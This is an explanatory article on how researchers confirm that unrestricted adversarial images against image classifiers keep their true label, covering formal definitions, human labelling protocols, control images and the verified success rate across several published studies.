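# How researchers check that an unrestricted adversarial example keeps its original label

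## What is an unrestricted adversarial example, and why must its label be checked?

An unrestricted adversarial example is an image that a classifier mislabels but people still classify correctly, with no limit on how much it may differ from any known image. A classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns an image one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or the names of objects. Research on adversarial examples began with small changes to known images. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, two groups independently used gradient optimisation in 2013 to find alterations that change a classifier's answer. The altered image could look unchanged to a person, and "humans still recognize it as part of the original class".

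Attackers outside the laboratory have less reason to keep their changes small. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) note that an attacker could put stickers on an existing stop sign, but could also manufacture a new one, in a different font and a smaller size, that drivers still read as a stop sign. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) write that people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches already crop the picture or film a television screen to evade automatic detection, and that their viewers tolerate this. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather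 than using optimisation.

When an attacker makes large changes to an image or invents a new one, someone has to confirm that the result shows what the attacker claims, a step that seemed unnecessary when changes were small.

### Budgets, threat models and oracles

An Lp norm measures the pixel difference between two images. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the L0 norm counts the pixels that differ, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make.

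*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defences, sets an L-infinity budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so a change of eight steps becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. Under this budget, a pixel value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels) by up to eight steps each, but changing a single value by nine steps breaks the budget. Brightening the whole photograph by twenty steps also breaks it, although a person would still recognise the same object.

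The budget is part of a threat model, which describes what the attacker knows, wants and may change. An attacker may want one particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. A white-box attacker knows the classifier completely, while a black-box attacker can at most send it images and see its answers. Gilmer and colleagues arrange the permitted changes on a scale from strict to loose. The strictest rule gives the attacker an image and requires them to return one that no person can tell from it. Looser rules let the attacker change the image visibly as long as its content stays the same, or submit any image with the required content, such as a cat. The loosest rule allows any image. Work on unrestricted adversarial examples drops the norm bound but keeps the requirement on content.

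That requirement needs an oracle, meaning a source of the true label. In practice the oracle is a group of human judges.

### Two definitions, and where each gets its label

Song and colleagues write f(x) for the classifier's answer to image x and o(x) for the oracle's. The oracle can answer only for images in a set O, roughly those that look realistic to people. Let T be a set of test images whose labels are known. The perturbation-based adversarial examples are then

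Aₚ = { x ∈ O : for some x′ ∈ T, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x) }.

In words, x lies within ε of a known image x′, the classifier is right about x′, the two images have the same true label, and the classifier is wrong about x. The unrestricted adversarial examples are

Aᵤ = { x ∈ O : o(x) ≠ f(x) },

that is, any image which people can label and which the classifier labels differently. The known image and the budget have dropped out. Every member of Aₚ also belongs to Aᵤ, and so does an untouched photograph that the classifier happens to get wrong, which is one reason why later authors add further conditions.

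Both formulas contain o(x), but researchers who work with Aₚ rarely ask anyone for it. They take o(x′) from the dataset and assume that x has the same label because it is close to x′. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) give a version of the usual definition with two conditions, a changed prediction and a distance of at most ε. They state that the true label stays the same as an assumption underlying these two, rather than as a third condition. Croce and colleagues likewise rely on budgets from the literature, chosen so that the true label "should stay the same". Once a field has accepted such a budget, an experimenter can attack thousands of images and count every wrong answer as a success without showing any of the images to a person.

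With Aᵤ there is no x′, hence no label to borrow. Song and colleagues made their images with a generator, a neural network trained to turn a random vector z and a class y into a picture of that class. To get a picture of a 3 that the classifier reads as something else, they fixed y at 3 and searched for a suitable z by minimising a sum of three terms:

- a term that falls as the attacked classifier becomes more confident in a wrong class;
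- a term that grows when z strays more than a small distance from a randomly drawn starting vector;
- a term that falls as a second classifier, trained together with the generator, becomes more confident that the picture shows a 3.

The intended label rests on the generator's training and another classifier's prediction. A 2019 review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, adds that the new picture should keep its class because the generator's input, z, is near its starting point. This applies the old argument from closeness to z rather than pixels, where it is weaker. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that small changes in z can produce large changes in the picture and even unrealistic images. The starting picture also came from the generator, so no person had labelled it either.

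Song and colleagues therefore showed the results to paid workers. In one test, they made 1,000 pictures of each handwritten digit to fool a classifier that came with a certificate, a proof that its output stays the same for every change in a stated set. The classifier got all of these pictures wrong by construction, so the fooling rate (the share of attempts that the classifier gets wrong, before any human check) was 100 per cent. The workers confirmed the intended digit in 86.6 per cent of the pictures overall, but in only 48.3 per cent of those meant to show a 1. The 86.6 per cent is the verified success rate, the share of attempts that fool the classifier and that people confirm as valid. Without the human check, the success rate for the digit 1 would have appeared about twice as high.

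### How attackers make such images

Generation from scratch, as in the work just described, produces a new picture of a chosen class. Recolouring changes the colours of an existing picture. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), Bhattad, Chong and colleagues did this with a network that colours black-and-white photographs. When the network turned a grey road blue, the classifier labelled the scene a tench, a kind of fish, although the car was still plainly visible. Texture edits blend in the texture of another picture, which Bhattad and colleagues also tried, while attribute edits alter one feature, such as the hair colour in a portrait. In a latent-space edit, such as *IDATA* (2026), an encoder compresses the image into a shorter code, the attacker changes that code, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. Spatial changes move parts of the picture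 instead of repainting them. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) does this by deforming the image's geometry.

Except when they generate an image from scratch, these methods usually start from an image with a known label. The new image can't be assumed to keep that label, because the two images no longer have to be nearly identical. Some latent-space attacks use an Lp budget to limit the change to the latent code. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for human evaluation of unrestricted attacks, still classes them as unrestricted because the resulting changes to the pixels have no bound.

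### How little of image space a norm ball covers

All images within a budget ε of a given image form a norm ball around it. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, a proposal for a contest between attackers and defenders, estimate what fraction of all possible images lies in such a ball around at least one ImageNet test image. (ImageNet is a large public collection of labelled photographs.)

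They take images of 229 × 229 pixels, which makes 52,441 pixels, with 256 possible values each. There are then 256^52,441 possible images. With an L-infinity budget of 16 steps, they allow each pixel 32 values, so one ball holds 32^52,441 images. The test set has 40,152 images, and if no two balls overlap, the fraction is

40,152 × 32^52,441 / 256^52,441 = 40,152 × (1/8)^52,441.

The base-10 logarithm of 8 is about 0.90309, and 52,441 times that is about 47,359. The factor 40,152 increases the fraction by between four and five powers of ten, to about 10^-47,354. The paper gives 10^-4,494, which does not follow from its formula.

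The estimate is rough in other ways too. A pixel that can move up to sixteen steps in either direction has 33 possible values, not 32, which shifts the exponent by about 700. The calculation also ignores colour, and with three channels the exponent would be near -142,000. With either correction, the balls still fill a vanishingly small part of the space.

Nearly all of those 256^52,441 images look like television static, and no one could name their class, so the count cannot be used to estimate how many recognisable pictures lie outside the balls. A new photograph of a goldfinch, however, will almost certainly lie outside every ball around the existing test images, and people will label it without trouble. In Brown and colleagues' contest, attackers need not stay near an image with a known label, so human judges must look at each submission to supply its class.

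### How an image loses its label

Judges may find that an altered image now belongs to another class. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. A classifier that labels the altered digit "5" is right, but a count of changed predictions would record its answer as a success for the attacker. The researchers also replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise to the original photograph, which left the goldfinch in place. Both changes had exactly the same L2 norm, so the norm cannot be used to distinguish them.

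Sometimes an image has no recognisable class. A search through a generator's codes can produce a smear that resembles no digit, and a strong edit can erase the original object. The classifier still returns a class, but there is no true class to compare it with. Tramèr and colleagues give their oracle a "garbage class" for such inputs, while Song and colleagues exclude them from the set O and gave their workers an "N/A" button. The same rule excludes fooling images, which are patterns of noise that a classifier assigns to a class with high confidence although people see nothing in them.

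Two classes can also fit the same image. Brown and colleagues built their contest around the choice between a bird and a bicycle, and they reject images that are ambiguous or whose content is not obvious. Otherwise, an attacker could take a photograph of a bird perched on a bicycle, push the classifier from one correct answer to the other, and report an error. Fazlija and colleagues limit their definition to originals with exactly one correct class, but an edit can still add a second class to the image.

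## What makes such an image a valid attack?

Researchers agree that a valid attack must do more than fool a classifier, but they disagree about the other requirements. Almost all require label preservation, which means that people must give the image the original's class or the one the attacker intended. Some also require that every judge find the image unambiguous, that it look realistic, or that nobody notice an alteration. An image can meet one of these conditions and fail another, so an attack's verified success rate depends partly on which conditions a study adopts.

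### Four conditions

The requirement that an adversarial image keep its original label predates the work on unrestricted examples. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) dealt with altered handwritten digits and already required that people still see the source class. The researchers checked this in a study with 349 online workers. The requirement does not specify how many people must agree. Song and colleagues use the majority answer from five workers, so a digit that three people read as a 7 and two as a 1 counts as a 7.

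Brown and colleagues are much stricter and reject an image unless at least three judges look at it and all of them answer "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. By giving a definite answer, a judge also states that no other judge will guess the opposite. The object must fill at least half of the picture, lie wholly inside the frame and have nothing in front of it. It must also be a real bird or bicycle rather than a toy, drawing or sculpture, although a photorealistic computer rendering is acceptable.

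"Unrestricted Adversarial Examples" sets up a contest in which a single confident error defeats a defence, though a defender who finds an accepted image ambiguous can appeal to a review board. The strict rules for accepting images make the test narrower, so a classifier could pass it and still fail on a bicycle half hidden by a parked car, which any driver would recognise.

Song and colleagues require realism by stipulating that an image must belong to O, the set of images that their oracle can label. They told workers to press the "N/A" button if an image fitted no class or did not seem "legitimate". Whether a worker accepted a legible but peculiar digit therefore depended on how that worker understood "legitimate". In some experiments the researchers tested realism separately by pairing each synthetic image with one from the dataset and asking workers to pick out the synthetic one.

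A realistic image can still show obvious signs of alteration. A photograph of a stop sign covered in stickers is realistic, but anyone can see that someone has tampered with the sign. Conversely, an altered image can fall short of photorealism without looking out of place in its dataset. Many ImageNet photographs are old, with low resolution and uneven lighting, and Fazlija and colleagues point out that an altered image with the same flaws matches the collection.

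Researchers also differ on what it means to notice an alteration. Under the strictest rule that Gilmer and colleagues describe, a person compares the altered image with the original, but Fazlija and colleagues have people judge the altered image on its own. If an attacker recolours a car from red to blue, anyone who sees both pictures will notice the change, while someone who sees only the blue car may not suspect that anything was altered.

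### A formal definition

Fazlija and colleagues found that papers and competition rules described unrestricted adversarial examples only loosely, so they wrote a formal definition, which they call Definition 1. It uses the following notation:

- 𝒳 is the source distribution, from which the original images come, and 𝒴 is the set of possible classes.
- P_H(y | x) is the distribution of classes that human annotators give to image x.
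- R_H(x) is a human rating of how modified x appears.
- f is the classifier under attack.
- T is a transformation with no Lp limit on the pixel change, and x′ = T(x) is the altered image.

The definition assumes that x has exactly one correct class c and that the classifier gets it right, so f(x) = c. The altered image x′ is then an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

1. Semantic preservation: arg max_y P_H(y | x) = arg max_y P_H(y | x′).
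2. Attack success: f(x′) ≠ arg max_y P_H(y | x′).
3. Δ-imperceptibility: |E[R_H(x′)] − E[R_H(x)]| ≤ Δ, for x drawn from 𝒳 and a chosen tolerance Δ > 0.

Here, "arg max" means the class with the most votes. Suppose that 20 people label a photograph of a lizard, and 19 say "lizard" while 1 says "snake". After an edit, 11 say "lizard" and 9 say "snake". Semantic preservation holds because "lizard" still has the most votes, although the image would fail a rule that required unanimity. If two more people switch to "snake", semantic preservation fails. The attack success condition also fails for a classifier that outputs "snake", because that label is now correct.

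E stands for the average. Raters place each image on a five-point scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and Fazlija and colleagues set Δ at 0.2, a twentieth of the scale. They based this figure on how much the average rating of unmodified photographs varied in simulations with their own data. If the unmodified photographs average 0.9, the altered images must average between 0.7 and 1.1. The upper limit is a little odd from an attacker's point of view, since it rules out altered images that people rate as clearly more real than the unmodified ones.

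The definition describes a single image, but the test for imperceptibility compares averages over many. Each participant sees a random selection and may never see both versions of the same picture. An attack could therefore meet the tolerance on average and still produce some obvious failures. Participants also rate only how modified an image seems, not what it shows, so the experiment doesn't test semantic preservation. None of the six attacks in the experiment met the tolerance. Under a strict reading of Definition 1, their typical output therefore doesn't count as an "unrestricted adversarial example", although the paper continues to use the term for it.

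Semantic preservation and Δ-imperceptibility both compare x′ with x. An image made from scratch has no x, so there is no earlier vote or rating to compare against. Fazlija and colleagues therefore leave out attacks such as Song and colleagues', and they call this a simplification.

Small changes would be enough to include images generated from scratch. An attacker who generates a picture of a 3 has chosen its class in advance, so that class could replace the vote on the original. Raters could compare generated pictures with real ones from the same collection, since the experiment already uses group averages. Because no picture has been altered, they would be judging whether each one looks real.

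### Five images under each condition

The images in this table are imaginary. The classifier assigns each one to a class other than the intended one, such as "dog" for the edited cat. The last column treats each row as typical of a batch of similar images, because the test for imperceptibility requires averages.

| Image | People name the intended class | Every judge finds it unambiguous | It looks realistic | Nobody notices an alteration | Definition 1 |
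|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brown lizard, recoloured an odd bright green | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No | Fails on imperceptibility |
| An unedited photograph of a toy bird, meant as "bird" | Probably | No, because it is a toy | Yes | Yes, there is none | Does not apply: no altered original |
| A handwritten 7, blurred until two judges in five read a 1 | Yes, by majority | No | Yes, as a poor scan | Depends on the other images | Passes only if the originals look similar |
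| A cat, edited seamlessly until everyone sees a dog | No | Yes, but as a dog | Yes | Yes | Fails on semantic preservation |
| A flawless synthetic stop sign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, there is none | Does not apply: no original |

As the cat example shows, an image can look unaltered without keeping its original label. Researchers who checked only whether the picture looked altered would accept it, then count the classifier's correct answer, "dog", as an error. Researchers who required every change to be imperceptible would reject the lizard picture, even though it exposes a real weakness, because people can easily name the animal and the classifier could not.

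The lizard's label also depends on the list of classes. ImageNet has a class called "green lizard", so changing the lizard's colour could change the correct label. The toy bird raises a similar question about whether "bird" includes toys, which Brown and colleagues settle by setting a rule. People are more likely to notice the blur on the 7 among crisp scans, where it looks like tampering, than among hurried phone photographs, where it looks normal.

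The stop sign meets all four conditions, but Definition 1 does not cover it because the definition requires an original image. The sign also resembles the threat Song and colleagues used to introduce the subject. That is a good reason to treat the requirement as a limit of the definition rather than part of what makes an attack valid.

### Does an attacker have to hide the change?

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or system in which an attacker would need an altered image that nobody could distinguish from the original, and found no convincing case. In their examples, what the attacker needs depends on who sees the image and what that person wants. The viewers of a pirated boxing match are on the attacker's side. When someone posts an intimate picture to harass the person in it, the victim must remain recognisable, but the people who come across it neither help the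 attacker nor guard against him. A thief who tries to unlock a stolen phone through its face recognition needs no human audience. The thief's image doesn't even have to keep its original label, so some real attacks on classifiers are not unrestricted adversarial examples in any of the senses above.

They apply the same reasoning to the examples other researchers use to justify small perturbations. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Both methods work in any light and from any angle, and neither requires knowledge of machine learning. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets might have some reason to keep an altered number plate close to the original, in case the police stop the car. But staff may review the speed camera's photographs, so simulated mud or a retractable cover would work better than a pattern that only confuses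 software.

Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with the best known defence against changes within an L-infinity budget of 0.3. They left alone every pixel within two steps of a bright part of the digit and changed the background freely, without trying to hide the changes. The classifier's accuracy fell to zero. In another attack, they drew a straight line across the image at a random angle, and it took a median of six tries to make the classifier err. These pictures would fail any test of imperceptibility. The researchers relied on their choice of changes, rather than on people's votes, to argue that the labels were preserved, though a digit's label is easy to judge when its strokes are intact.

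Fazlija and colleagues argue that visible changes invite detection, and that a core characteristic of adversarial images is that people should find them as natural and unmodified as possible. Gilmer and colleagues partly agree, since an attacker whose changes are harder to see can deny them more easily and may be able to use the attack for longer. Some of their scenarios include observers, such as guards beside a face-recognition camera or social network users who can report a post. A site might also ban an attacker after the first attempt.

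People can notice a change without suspecting an attack. Drivers, for example, see muddy number plates and scratched road signs all the time. In Gilmer and colleagues' scenario, the guards do not know the faces on the banned list and look only for covered faces and strange behaviour, so a disguise has to pass for a real face but does not have to resemble the wearer's own. This is a reason to require that the image look like a genuine input, which is close to realism. It is a much weaker reason to require that nobody can tell the altered image from its original.

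Hiding the change may not help the attacker if a person checks the image. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a forged cheque that a cash machine reads as a larger sum than the one written on it. A bank teller who looks at the cheque will see the smaller sum and reverse the payment, however well the forger hid the change. The image is a valid attack because it keeps its original label, but this also lets any human reviewer see that the machine was wrong.

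Imperceptibility therefore belongs in the threat model when someone is watching and would act on signs of tampering, not in the general definition of a valid attack. It is still worth testing even when attackers don't need it, because many papers have claimed that people cannot see their changes. Fazlija and colleagues set out to check that claim.

### If people define the label, can people be fooled?

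Under Song and colleagues' definition, the oracle and the classifier must disagree, written o(x) ≠ f(x). If human judgment is both the oracle and the "classifier" under attack, the condition becomes o(x) ≠ o(x), which no image can meet, so people could never be wrong about an image.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) reject the definition for this reason. They define an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake, whether or not people would make the same one. Mistakes are easy to identify in some tasks, such as deciding whether a number is prime, because the correct answer doesn't depend on what a hurried person guesses. They are harder to identify with images, because an edited photograph probably no longer records any real scene. The researchers admit that it is philosophically difficult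 to say what the real class of such a picture is.

To get around this, they keep the label of the clean image and assume that their perturbations are too small to change it. In their experiment, they showed pictures for about 70 milliseconds, and people made more errors on the attacked ones. These count as errors because people who can look for as long as they like generally still see the original class. The evidence for this is fairly thin. The researchers surveyed 13 participants by email about one picture, a spider that hurried viewers often took for a snake. For the rest, they invite readers to look at the printed examples.

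Without the time limit, this solution fails. Elsayed and colleagues include a picture of a cat that looks like a dog even after a long look, though they did not use it in the experiment. One can say that the picture fools people or that it has become a picture of a dog, and there is no more careful viewer to decide between the two. They write that anyone who wants to fool people without a time limit will need "a better ground truth signal than visual labeling by humans".

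The true label of an edited photograph could be the animal that stood in front of the camera. By that standard, a photo of a cat edited to look like a dog still shows a cat, and people who see a dog are mistaken. But the handwritten 3 that Tramèr and colleagues turned into a 5 would also still be a 3, which is a strange result. The standard can't be applied to a picture made from scratch, because there is no original to refer to. It is also doubtful that people could be mistaken in this way about digits and road signs, since a shape is a 7 or a stop sign because people read it as one.

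In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), researchers used "robustified" neural networks to compute small image changes that strongly altered the category people reported and could steer them towards one chosen in advance. Changes of similar size from standard networks left people's answers stable. The paper describes the effect as a disruption of human perception, but on Song and colleagues' definition, the images have new labels. A classifier that changes its answer along with the people is therefore fooled under the paper's description but correct under Song and colleagues' definition.

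People's answers also depend on what they think they are reporting. For *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), researchers showed people 100 altered digits that a network had misread and asked which digit they thought the machine had seen. They found that 89 per cent of participants picked the machine's answer more often than chance would predict, although in earlier studies people had kept to the original digit when they simply named what they saw. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how much such agreement means, because in its experiments agreement between people and networks fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and the answers on offer. Label preservation concerns what people themselves take the picture to show, so their guesses about the machine do not establish the image's label.

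People's labels may be good enough for testing a classifier if people agree with each other, even if they are sometimes wrong. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), 60 participants sorted images into categories. By the more cautious estimate, each person's answer matched the other participants' answers about 85 to 87 per cent of the time. Four robust classifiers matched people's answers only 49 to 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Agreement among people gives researchers a far steadier standard than another classifier could, although it does not prove that the shared answer is true.

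## How do studies ask people which class an image shows?

In a labelling study, researchers show people the attacked images, ask which class each one belongs to, and accept an image if most people choose the class that the attacker intended. The protocols otherwise differ widely. One team collected three answers per image and another collected sixty. Some teams let people choose from the whole list of classes, while another named one class and asked whether the image showed it. People confirmed over 99 per cent of the images in one study, but only 70 per cent of one group of images in another.

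### From a batch of images to a set of labels

Researchers first choose which images to show people. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* used a generator to make pictures of cars, cats and ten kinds of scene, and attacked them in two ways. One attack altered the generator's "noise" inputs, which control fine detail. The other altered its "style" inputs, which control broader features such as colour and pose, and sometimes which objects appear. The sample contained 200 pictures per class for each attack, or 4,800 in total. Every class had the same number of pictures, so an easily recognised class could not raise the overall recognition rate just by being common.

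Song and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to label the images. Each task contained ten images, and each image came with a row of buttons, one for every class, plus the "N/A" button. The workers for "Fine-grained Synthesis" saw nine images on a screen with a list of possible labels, and the paper doesn't mention a "none" button.

Song and colleagues collected five answers per image, and the other team collected three. Both used the majority answer as the final label. That label does not show how close the vote was, and all five workers agreed on only about half of Song and colleagues' images.

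In "Fine-grained Synthesis", the majority answer matched the intended class for 99.2 per cent of the pictures. The figure was 99.7 per cent for noise edits and 98.7 per cent for style edits, so about 7 noise-edited pictures and 31 style-edited ones did not match. The researchers say style edits did worse because they make coarser changes, which left a few pictures unrecognisable. They also stopped each attack as soon as the classifier made a mistake, usually within 15 small steps, which probably helps to explain why so few pictures no longer looked like their intended class.

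### Was it the worker, the generator or the attack?

When workers don't confirm an image's label, the attack may have ruined the image, the workers may have been careless, or the generator may have produced a poor image to begin with. Researchers use control images to separate these causes.

Song and colleagues tested their workers on ordinary MNIST digits, and 99.6 per cent of the majority answers were correct. The 2015 study with 349 online workers included a similar check, in which 74 people looked at three unaltered digits each and named 95.3 per cent of them correctly. Only one person labelled each digit in that check. The difference may come partly from voting, since one careless answer can't decide the label when five people vote.

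A test on ordinary digits shows that the workers can do the task, but not how often the generator would fail without an attack. Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2024) measured that failure rate separately in *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*. Their method, ScoreAG, uses a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. At each step, ScoreAG also adjusts the picture to push the classifier towards a wrong answer. It can alter an existing photograph or make a new picture from scratch. The researchers asked 60 people to label 200 CIFAR-10 pictures, split into four equal groups, and took the class with the most votes as the human answer.

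| Group of 50 pictures | Classifier correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, unaltered | 98% | 100% |
| Photographs, altered to fool the classifier | 2% | 94% |
| Generated from scratch, no attack | 94% | 94% |
| Generated from scratch to fool the classifier | 0% | 70% |

People failed to confirm 15 of the 50 pictures in the last group, but they also failed to confirm 3 of the 50 that the generator made without any attack. The attack therefore seems to account for most, but not all, of the failures. The exact split is uncertain because each group had only 50 pictures and the pictures differed between groups. The altered photographs started from scenes that people could already recognise, and people confirmed them much more often, even though their average L2 distance from the originals was 0.68, above the usual limit of 0.5.

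### Judging the original first

Another way to deal with a generator's failures is to remove them before counting anything. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, did this for pictures from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Their attack changes a generator's internal values while it is making a picture. In one example, it darkened the sky above a volcano, added lava and rocks, and made the classifier answer "goldfish". They proceeded as follows:

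1. The generator makes a picture of a volcano. The researchers skip it if the classifier does not call it a volcano.
2. They pick a wrong class at random and alter the picture until the classifier gives that answer.
3. A judge sees the unaltered picture and the label "volcano". The judge can answer that the picture shows a volcano, that it shows something else, that its content is unclear, or that it shows nothing meaningful.
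4. If the judge accepts the unaltered picture, the altered one appears beside it with the same four answers.
5. Five judges vote on the unaltered picture. If a majority accepts it, the judges who accepted it vote on the altered version.

The judges could also click a button to search the web for images, which is useful for unfamiliar labels such as "redshank", a wading bird.

On average, for each combination of classifier and type of change, the judges looked at 192 unaltered pictures and rejected 53, or about 28 per cent. Without this step, the researchers would have blamed the attack for many pictures that didn't show their intended class even before it.

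A drawback of this procedure is that judges who doubted the original don't vote on the altered version. If only three of the five judges accept the original, two votes are apparently enough to confirm the altered picture. The remaining judges are also the ones most willing to see a volcano in that scene.

Dunn and colleagues also attacked a set of celebrity portraits, but lacked the resources for independent judges. They inspected the results themselves and concluded that most had kept their labels. This is weaker evidence than a vote, because they had designed the attack and knew what each picture was supposed to show.

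### A questionnaire for birds and bicycles

Brown and colleagues needed labels that could decide a contest with prize money, so they wrote a longer questionnaire. The first question is whether a bird, or any depiction of one, appears anywhere in the photograph. A judge can answer "definitely yes", "definitely no", or one of two unsure answers that still record a best guess. The next question is the same, but about bicycles.

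If the judge rules out one class and thinks the other might be present, they mark the pixels that belong to the largest bird or bicycle. They then answer true or false to a statement about each remaining condition, such as whether anything blocks the object.

The opening question includes toys and cartoons, even though a toy bird cannot count as a valid "bird", because a picture of a bird can also disqualify a bicycle image. Suppose someone submits a photograph of a bicycle with a cartoon bird painted on its frame. If the question covered only real birds, a judge could answer "definitely no" and the image might pass as an unambiguous bicycle. Under the actual wording, the painted bird counts, so the image fails. The organisers can use the marked pixels to measure whether the object fills half the picture, instead of relying on the judge's impression.

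This protocol uses the judges' unanimous answer as the label, and the organisers compare it with the classifier's answer. It doesn't require an intended class. An attacker who tried to make an image of a bicycle but produced one that every judge called a bird would still win if the classifier called it a bicycle.

Because the judges must be unanimous, each additional judge makes acceptance harder, whereas under a majority vote additional judges would mainly make the result more stable. Brown and colleagues planned to publish every judge's answers with the images so that other researchers could recount the votes under a looser rule.

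### The attack on certified classifiers

Song and colleagues attacked two certified MNIST classifiers, including the one that misread their digits. For changes of up to 0.1, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the certificates guaranteed that no attack could succeed on more than 35.0 per cent of images for one classifier and 5.8 per cent for the other. The researchers made 1,000 pictures of each digit for each classifier. The table gives the percentage that workers confirmed as the intended digit.

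| Intended digit | Classifier with the 35.0% limit | Classifier with the 5.8% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 | 94.2 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 57.3 |
| 2 | 86.7 | 92.2 |
| 3 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| 4 | 94.7 | 93.7 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 89.6 |
| 6 | 93.4 | 95.7 |
| 7 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| 8 | 96.8 | 96.3 |
| 9 | 95.0 | 93.5 |
| All digits | 86.6 | 88.8 |

Every picture had already fooled its classifier, so the percentages measure only how often people still saw the right digit in such a picture, not how easily the classifiers made mistakes.

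The digit 1 accounts for almost four in ten of the failures against each classifier. Without it, the overall figures would rise to about 91 and 92 per cent. Song and colleagues do not explain why the 1s failed so often, and their figures do not separate pictures that looked like another digit from pictures that looked like no digit. In all the MNIST attacks, they gave zero weight to the search term that uses a second classifier to preserve the intended digit. This may be relevant, because it left only the generator's training to keep a 1 looking like a 1 during the search.

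The count is stricter than the researchers' definition of an unrestricted adversarial example. Suppose a picture is meant to be a 1, but every worker sees a 7 and the classifier labels it a 4. The picture meets the definition because people and the classifier disagree. The researchers still count it as a failure in their table because no worker saw a 1.

The 88.8 per cent is also not directly comparable with the certificate's 5.8 per cent. The certificate limits the share of existing digits that an attacker can turn into errors with small changes, while Song and colleagues' figure is the share of newly made, already misclassified pictures that people could read. The researchers note that their result does not break the certificate, because their attack is not restricted to the size of change the certificate covers. The result does show that a classifier with a strong certificate can still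 misclassify thousands of legible digits.

They found similar rates for classifiers with adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. Workers confirmed the labels of 85.2 per cent of the attacked pictures for MNIST, 84.2 per cent for photographs of house numbers, and 91.1 per cent for portraits that the classifier sorted into male and female.

Another experiment reversed the order of the two checks. The researchers took digits that had fooled an adversarially trained classifier, kept only the ones that workers had confirmed, and gave them to other classifiers. The classifier with the 5.8 per cent limit misread 15.7 per cent of these digits, and 37.0 per cent when the attack also added noise. Because people had already confirmed the images, these error rates show more directly how an attack on one classifier affects another.

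### Verified success rate

To compare attacks fairly, researchers need the verified success rate, which is the product of two fractions:

verified success rate = (fooling images ÷ attempts) × (valid fooling images ÷ fooling images).

The first fraction is the fooling rate, and the second comes from the human check.

Suppose researchers try two attacks 1,000 times each. Attack A makes drastic edits and fools the classifier 920 times, but people give the original label to only 40 per cent of those images. Attack B makes milder edits and fools the classifier 450 times, and people give the original label to 98 per cent of those images.

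| | Fooling rate | Valid share of fooling images | Verified success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 92% | 40% | 36.8% |
| Attack B | 45% | 98% | 44.1% |

Attack A appears twice as strong as attack B before people check the images, but attack B produces more valid examples (441 versus 368). Rankings of defences can reverse in the same way, because a classifier that seems weak under attack A may have made many of its apparent errors on images that no longer show the original class.

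Published comparisons of attacks often include only the fooling rate. Kollovieh and colleagues compared ScoreAG with four other unrestricted attacks on CIFAR-10. The classifier's accuracy fell to 14.4 per cent under DiffAttack, one of the four, and to zero under ScoreAG. But people labelled only ScoreAG's images, and the researchers note that none of the work on the competing unrestricted attacks had included such a human study. The accuracy figures alone therefore cannot establish that ScoreAG is the strongest of the five, though it may well be.

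Song and colleagues make a similarly mismatched comparison. They call their 86.6 per cent success rate comparable to the 86.0 per cent of a conventional attack with a budget of 0.31. Their 86.6 per cent is what remained after people rejected the invalid images, but the 86.0 per cent appears to be a fooling rate, because they describe no label vote on the conventional attack's images.

The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. Song and colleagues' published procedure restarts from a new random vector whenever a search fails to fool the classifier, and the success rate excludes the failed searches. Kollovieh and colleagues likewise discarded generated images that the classifier labelled correctly until they had 50 that it labelled incorrectly. Their 70 per cent is therefore the share of fooling images that were valid. If they had counted the discarded images as attempts, the verified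 success rate would have been lower.

Leaving out failed attempts is reasonable if the attacker can run the classifier privately, because the attacker can then discard failures with little effort, but it is misleading if the attacker gets only a few tries.

Dunn and colleagues counted differently. They started with pictures that both the classifier and the judges had labelled correctly, and counted an attempt as a failure if the altered picture no longer showed its original class. They report that changing values throughout the generator succeeded on more than 80 per cent of the starting pictures for each of four classifiers.

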